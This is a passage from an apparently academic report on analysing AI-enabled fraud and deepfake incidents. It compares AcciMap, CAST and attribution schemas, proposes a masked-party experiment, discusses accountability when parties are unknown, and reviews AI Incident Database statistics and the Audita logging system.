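Coders agree much more often when they only code the parties. The models that coded the DISC incidents, for example, reached a kappa of at least 0.86 for providers. Their task was easier because they chose from a few statuses and had to support each choice with a quotation, whereas an analyst connecting 37 factors has hundreds of possible links to consider.

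When two coders both enter "unknown" for the tool maker, they agree that the articles don't identify it. If they are right, the label is a valid description of the articles. But their agreement doesn't show who made the tool, whether anyone else knows, or whether an investigator could find out, and adding more coders with the same articles wouldn't change that.

In the Ressa fraud, for example, the deployer's DISC status would change from "unknown" to "described" once Rappler published its report, although the facts about who committed the fraud had not changed. Careful coders would probably have agreed almost perfectly on the status both before and after the report.

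High agreement can also hide how little the data vary. If the tool maker were unknown in every incident in a sample, two coders would agree on every one, but kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

Disagreement between AcciMap analysts can be more informative than agreement. If two competent analysts draw different arrows from the same articles, readers learn that the articles don't settle what caused what. But readers can only see the disagreement if both diagrams are published, and most incidents get at most one.

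### An experiment with masked parties

None of these studies hid a party from the analysts, so they can't establish how well AcciMap or CAST works without one. A fair experiment would start with accidents that investigators have explained thoroughly, and then conceal some of what they learned. It could run as follows:

1. The organisers choose several accidents that have detailed official reports but are not famous. Most safety specialists would recognise the Uber crash, and so would any language model taking part. At least one case should be a fraud or an attack.
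2. Before anyone else sees the files, independent experts write an answer key. It lists the parties, the factors and links that the investigation established, and some decoys, which are plausible factors that investigators checked and ruled out. For the Uber crash, broken street lights would be a good decoy.
3. The organisers prepare three versions of each file. One is complete. In another, roles replace the names of certain parties. In the last, the organisers also remove all the evidence that investigators obtained only because they knew who those parties were.
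4. They assign analysts at random to a version and an approach: AcciMap, CAST, coding the parties with a database schema, or simply listing causes and recommendations without any method.
5. Scorers who don't know which version an analyst had compare the results with the key.

Removing names and removing evidence have to be separate steps because their effects differ. For example, an analyst could still read about the one-second delay in braking if only Uber's name were hidden, but probably not if the company's data were also removed.

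| Part of the result | Earns credit if | Loses credit if |
|---|---|---|
| Party | It held that role, whether or not the analyst can name it | No such party was involved |
| Factor | It is on the key | It is a decoy |
| Link | The investigation established it | The investigation ruled it out |
| "Unknown" or an open question | The answer is in the complete file but not in the analyst's version | The analyst's own version contained the answer |
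| Recommendation | It would probably have prevented or reduced the harm | It would have made no difference |

Decoys are important because a method that encourages guessing will produce some lucky hits. Suppose there are 20 factors on the key and 10 decoys. An analyst who lists 15 of the factors and 8 decoys has more hits than one who lists 12 factors and no decoys, but is a worse guide to what happened. Decoys also avoid a problem in the 30-analyst study, where every method had a low false-alarm rate because each choice left so many other options to count as correct rejections. If an analyst proposes a factor that is neither on the key nor a decoy, the scorers should look for it in the complete file before marking it wrong.

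The organisers should report each row separately, since a database schema will score zero on factors, which would lower any combined total. They should also test the schema on the job it was designed for, by asking other people to find similar incidents in a large collection using each analyst's output. The schema would probably outperform the other methods on this test by a wide margin.

Two additions would help explain the results. Half of the AcciMap analysts could receive a template without a regulator row. If they listed fewer regulatory decoys but about as many true regulatory factors, the row would be prompting guesses. Analysts could also grade each factor as documented, inferred or conjectured, so that scorers could check whether documented factors were right more often.

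The experiment would take a lot of work. Four approaches and three versions make 12 groups, so ten analysts per group would mean 120 analyses for each accident. The answer key would also reflect the investigators' own ideas about how accidents happen. Accidents with extensive official records may also differ from the frauds that nobody investigates.

The most useful comparison would be between the AcciMap and CAST groups and the group with no method, all using the version with the least evidence. If the AcciMap group found no more true factors than the group with no method but listed more decoys, an analyst with a few news articles would do better without AcciMap.

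## Accountability when a party cannot be named

Even if researchers established that a method was reliable and valid, its findings wouldn't settle who should answer for the harm. A fraud victim may want to spare other people the same loss, but may also want compensation or a prosecution. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as an arrangement in which a party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, which can then impose consequences. A party that nobody can identify can't explain its conduct or face consequences, although prevention depends less on identifying the parties involved.

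### Why CAST sets blame aside

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) writes that people may investigate an accident either to assign blame or to understand why it happened and prevent another. She argues that seeking blame hinders prevention because investigators tend to stop once they have found someone to blame. Fixing only the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, for example, would have left NASA's poor problem reporting and flawed decision-making in place. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 had a different physical cause but many of the same organisational causes.

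Blame also makes witnesses less open. People disagree about causes partly because they differ in rank. In research that Leveson cites, senior people tended to blame workers, while those lower down tended to blame the organisation.

When the culprit is unidentified, an investigation meant to assign blame has no obvious stopping point. Investigators may stop at "scammers", which explains very little, or go on to blame the nearest company they can identify.

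Blaming somebody can still be attractive. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied organisational accidents, observes that responses such as "blame and train" reduce anxiety because managers are seen to be doing something, even if the system is no safer. The habit seems to persist, since the overview of the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) still encourages companies to move from a culture of blame to one of learning.

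RoSPA's *Learning from safety failure*, guidance from a British accident-prevention charity, suggests that a completely blame-free approach may be unrealistic, because everyone at work has some responsibility for safety. It recommends a "just culture", which usually means that people aren't punished for honest mistakes but are held accountable for reckless or deliberate acts. This suits AI fraud better than a blanket rule against blame, because it can protect an overworked advertisement reviewer without also protecting the fraudster.

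### What followed 962 incidents

If naming the parties led to accountability, there should be more accountability for incidents with known developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 10 March 2025 version of the AI Incident Database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They published percentages, so the incident counts below are approximate.

| Who is known | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
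|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer, and they are the same | 45% | 433 |
| Developer and deployer, and they are different | 26.5% | 255 |
| Only one of the two | 19% | 184 |
| Neither | 9.4% | 90 |

By this count, the developer is unknown in at most 28.5% of incidents, whereas the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the figure at almost half. The gap may come from different dates or from different treatment of vague labels. Richards and colleagues counted "unknown hacker" as unknown, but they describe their data cleaning as limited, so labels like "scammers" may have been counted as known.

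Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They intended the tag for public statements by the developer or deployer, but also used it for reactions by victims, schools and lawmakers. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports on 48 incidents. Only five were official statements by a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five explained what the company would do differently.

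Incidents in which one known party was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Incidents in which neither party was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. The response rates were therefore roughly 4% (16 of 433) and 16% (14 of 90). Richards and colleagues conclude that having identifiable parties doesn't necessarily bring more accountability, and that incidents without identifiable parties, 80% of which involved deepfakes, drew the greatest demand for legislation.

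The figures show that naming a party does not ensure accountability, but they don't show that anonymity increases it, because the two groups had different kinds of response. When neither the developer nor the deployer is known, the response can't come from either, so the 16% measures public reaction. The tag is also a poor measure of what happens to known companies, since a company can pay a fine or settle a lawsuit without any report in the database carrying the tag. Editors started tagging just as deepfake incidents were becoming common, which may have raised the deepfake share.

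The evidence on legislation relies heavily on one case, with 21 tagged responses, involving fake nude images of students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Police had difficulty tracing who made the images because they recovered none. Parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would make it a crime to share such images without consent and require AI tools to disclose that their output is generated. Public anger at the lack of a legal remedy seems to have driven much of this response.

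It would be risky to expect the same after an investment fraud. About 44 of the incidents in which neither party was known were scams, and Richards and colleagues describe no comparable campaign after any of them. In one scam, a French woman sent $850,000 to someone posing as Brad Pitt.

Other findings by Richards and colleagues suggest that the victim's power and the law matter more than whether the company is named. When Microsoft's technology harmed users, the company published a blog post, but when it harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month. This compares two incidents, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative. They also found seven incidents that drew a response after a company that both built and ran the system harmed its users. In three of the seven, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law.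 Most of the other responses had little substance.

These patterns describe the database, which isn't a representative sample of AI harms. Its reports are almost all in English and come from news media, which favour surprising or controversial events. A few prolific contributors also shape it. One told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding reports to an incident when articles contained nothing new or when they ran out of time. An incident with few recorded responses may therefore have drawn many that nobody submitted.

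### Whether a long list of causes lets the wrongdoer escape

Systemic analysis might make accountability even harder. The decision to fake Ressa's endorsement is only one of 15 factors in the AcciMap of the fraud. Leveson deliberately avoids ranking causes by importance. A careless company could point to such a diagram and argue that it was one contributor among many.

Companies already respond to criticism by pointing to other parties. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a hospital system for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors than advertised, said that customers could adjust it themselves. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers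 call the problem of "many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning.

Explaining a harm and allocating responsibility for it are separate tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. CAST analysts collect evidence on all four, since they ask what each controller did, believed and could have done.

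In the Ressa fraud, Meta knew about the fake when it left up the page that had posted it, so it is more accountable for leaving the page up than for the hours before Rappler's report, when it may have known nothing. The fraudsters are the most accountable on all four criteria, and an AcciMap does not prevent a prosecutor from charging them.

This reply works only if somebody carries out the second task. If only an accident report is published, the platform receives recommendations and nobody is held accountable for the fraud. The reply also fails for an unidentified tool maker, because an analyst who doesn't know what the maker knew or could control can't tell whether the maker was careless.

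### Whether the visible party takes the burden

The opposite criticism applies to attribution schemas, which can leave the burden with whichever party is easiest to see, often a platform or a famous brand. Large technology companies are developers or deployers in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. That may reflect how widely people use their products, but it probably also reflects how easily reporters recognise the companies.

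Traceability can count against a company. Google appears as the developer in the incident involving the fake image of Trump with a walker because its tools leave a watermark. If the image had come from a tool without one, the developer field would probably contain only a general label. If customers or regulators used these entries to rank companies, companies would have a reason to stop marking their output.

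Systemic methods don't avoid the problem, since every recommendation that survived in the Ressa analyses was for a company whose conduct investigators could observe.

For prevention, Leveson endorses the safety researcher William Haddon's view that the choice of countermeasures should not depend on which cause mattered most. Priority should go to the factors that are easiest to change, that we have the most control over, and whose change would prevent large classes of accidents. A platform's advertisement checks meet these conditions well, so an investigation can recommend better checks without finding that the platform was the main culprit.

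Platforms can also make other parties harder to identify. Richards and colleagues point out that people can post deepfakes under names that nobody can verify, without declaring a source. In the public debates they studied, lawmakers focused almost entirely on punishing the perpetrator and paid little attention to the companies that made the perpetrator hard to find.

The complaint is much stronger when people use the record to assign liability. Making a platform pay for the whole loss might compensate the victim, but it would give an unidentified tool maker no reason to change its product. A partial remedy is to record the missing party's position, as DISC coders do when they enter an upstream provider as "unknown", and to publish the number of these entries beside any ranking of companies. Readers would then know how many incidents the ranking leaves out.

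### Why firms in a chain may not see one another

Cobbe and colleagues explain why the visible company often can't name the others. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. Companies that sell access to AI models over the internet typically make few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions. Their customers usually have no access to the model itself.

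The chain can also change each time somebody uses the product. In one of their examples, software that detects a face in a video sends it to a separate recognition service, which may have its own suppliers. If no face appears, that service is not involved. A list of suppliers made in advance could therefore be wrong for the use that caused harm.

Some of this obscurity benefits suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues describe contracts in which suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through its use. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, researchers have also done relatively little to document which organisations supply which.

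Lawmakers can make matters worse by assigning responsibility to the wrong party. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, published a review of the Cobbe paper noting that most proposed rules assume that some party has the power to control the system. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of the EU AI Act as proposed when they wrote. Under that proposal, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its supplier hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the supplier had trained and tested the model. The supplier would then have had none of those duties, though it could have met them and the customer couldn't.

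Proposed ways to identify parties further along a supply chain include identity checks on customers and technical tracking of data as it passes between firms. EU law also gives people a right to know who has received their personal data. But if the company holding the data doesn't know the recipients' identities, it may give only their categories. The answer could then be much like a database label such as "voice cloning technology developers".

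Cobbe and colleagues also advise distinguishing firms that shape the outcome from those that a customer could replace without affecting it. In the Ressa fraud, the video host Wistia was probably replaceable. The maker of the voice tool may also have been, if other tools were just as good. If so, finding the maker would matter for accountability but might do little to prevent the next fraud.

### One record for learning and liability

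Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a technical solution for groups of AI agents and robots that work together, for example in a factory. Their system, Audita, is meant to provide one record for both blame-free analysis of the CAST kind and decisions about liability. It works as follows:

1. Each participant signs every message with a secret digital key, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends.
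2. The system regularly seals the messages with a cryptographic code, so that later changes or deletions are detectable. The machine's vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator can all check the same record.
3. After an accident, the software traces the citations backwards and discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It calculates how far the outcome depended on each remaining action, then reruns the events without the suspected causes to check.
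5. It reports whether each participant had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether this affected the outcome and how serious the harm was.

The degree of responsibility in the fourth step is:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a minimal set of actions the software must change to avert the accident, and W is any set of other facts it must hold fixed for the test. Suppose two robots each receive a command that would cause a collision by itself. The software must change both commands to prevent the collision, so each command has a responsibility of 1/2. If the collision required both commands, changing either would prevent it, and each would have a responsibility of 1. The numbers are degrees of responsibility, not shares of it, so they needn't add up to 1.

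Omissions also count, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. A participant that kept to its registered duties can be a cause of the accident but is not culpable under Audita. Culpability therefore depends on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causes the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

In Du and Chen's 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while language models given the same cases always blamed somebody, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". Human investigators may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to be wary of any procedure that assumes someone is at fault. Du and Chen based their scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, but haven't tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems.

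Audita can't help with a party that never joins, because such a party has no key, signs no messages and has no registered duties. If a participant deletes a message that others have cited, the gap is visible and the system can identify whose message is missing, but an outsider's actions leave no such gap. Du and Chen measured a version of this problem by moving 31% of the coordination between participants outside the record. Audita assigned no blame wrongly, but 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible.

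The record would not cover a fraudster running a voice model at home. If Meta, Microsoft and Wistia had all used such a system during the Ressa fraud, investigators might have been able to establish when each company learned of the fake and what it did next, but the record of the video would begin with the upload to Wistia. Platforms could refuse files without a signed history, but this would also exclude many honest users. A fraudster could also get around the rule by playing the fake on a screen and filming it with a phone that signs its recordings.

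Using one record for both purposes also brings back Leveson's concern about openness. Signed messages could show that a platform's software approved an advertisement, but not why managers had given reviewers so little time. Investigators would have to ask the managers, who may say less if their answers could become evidence against them.
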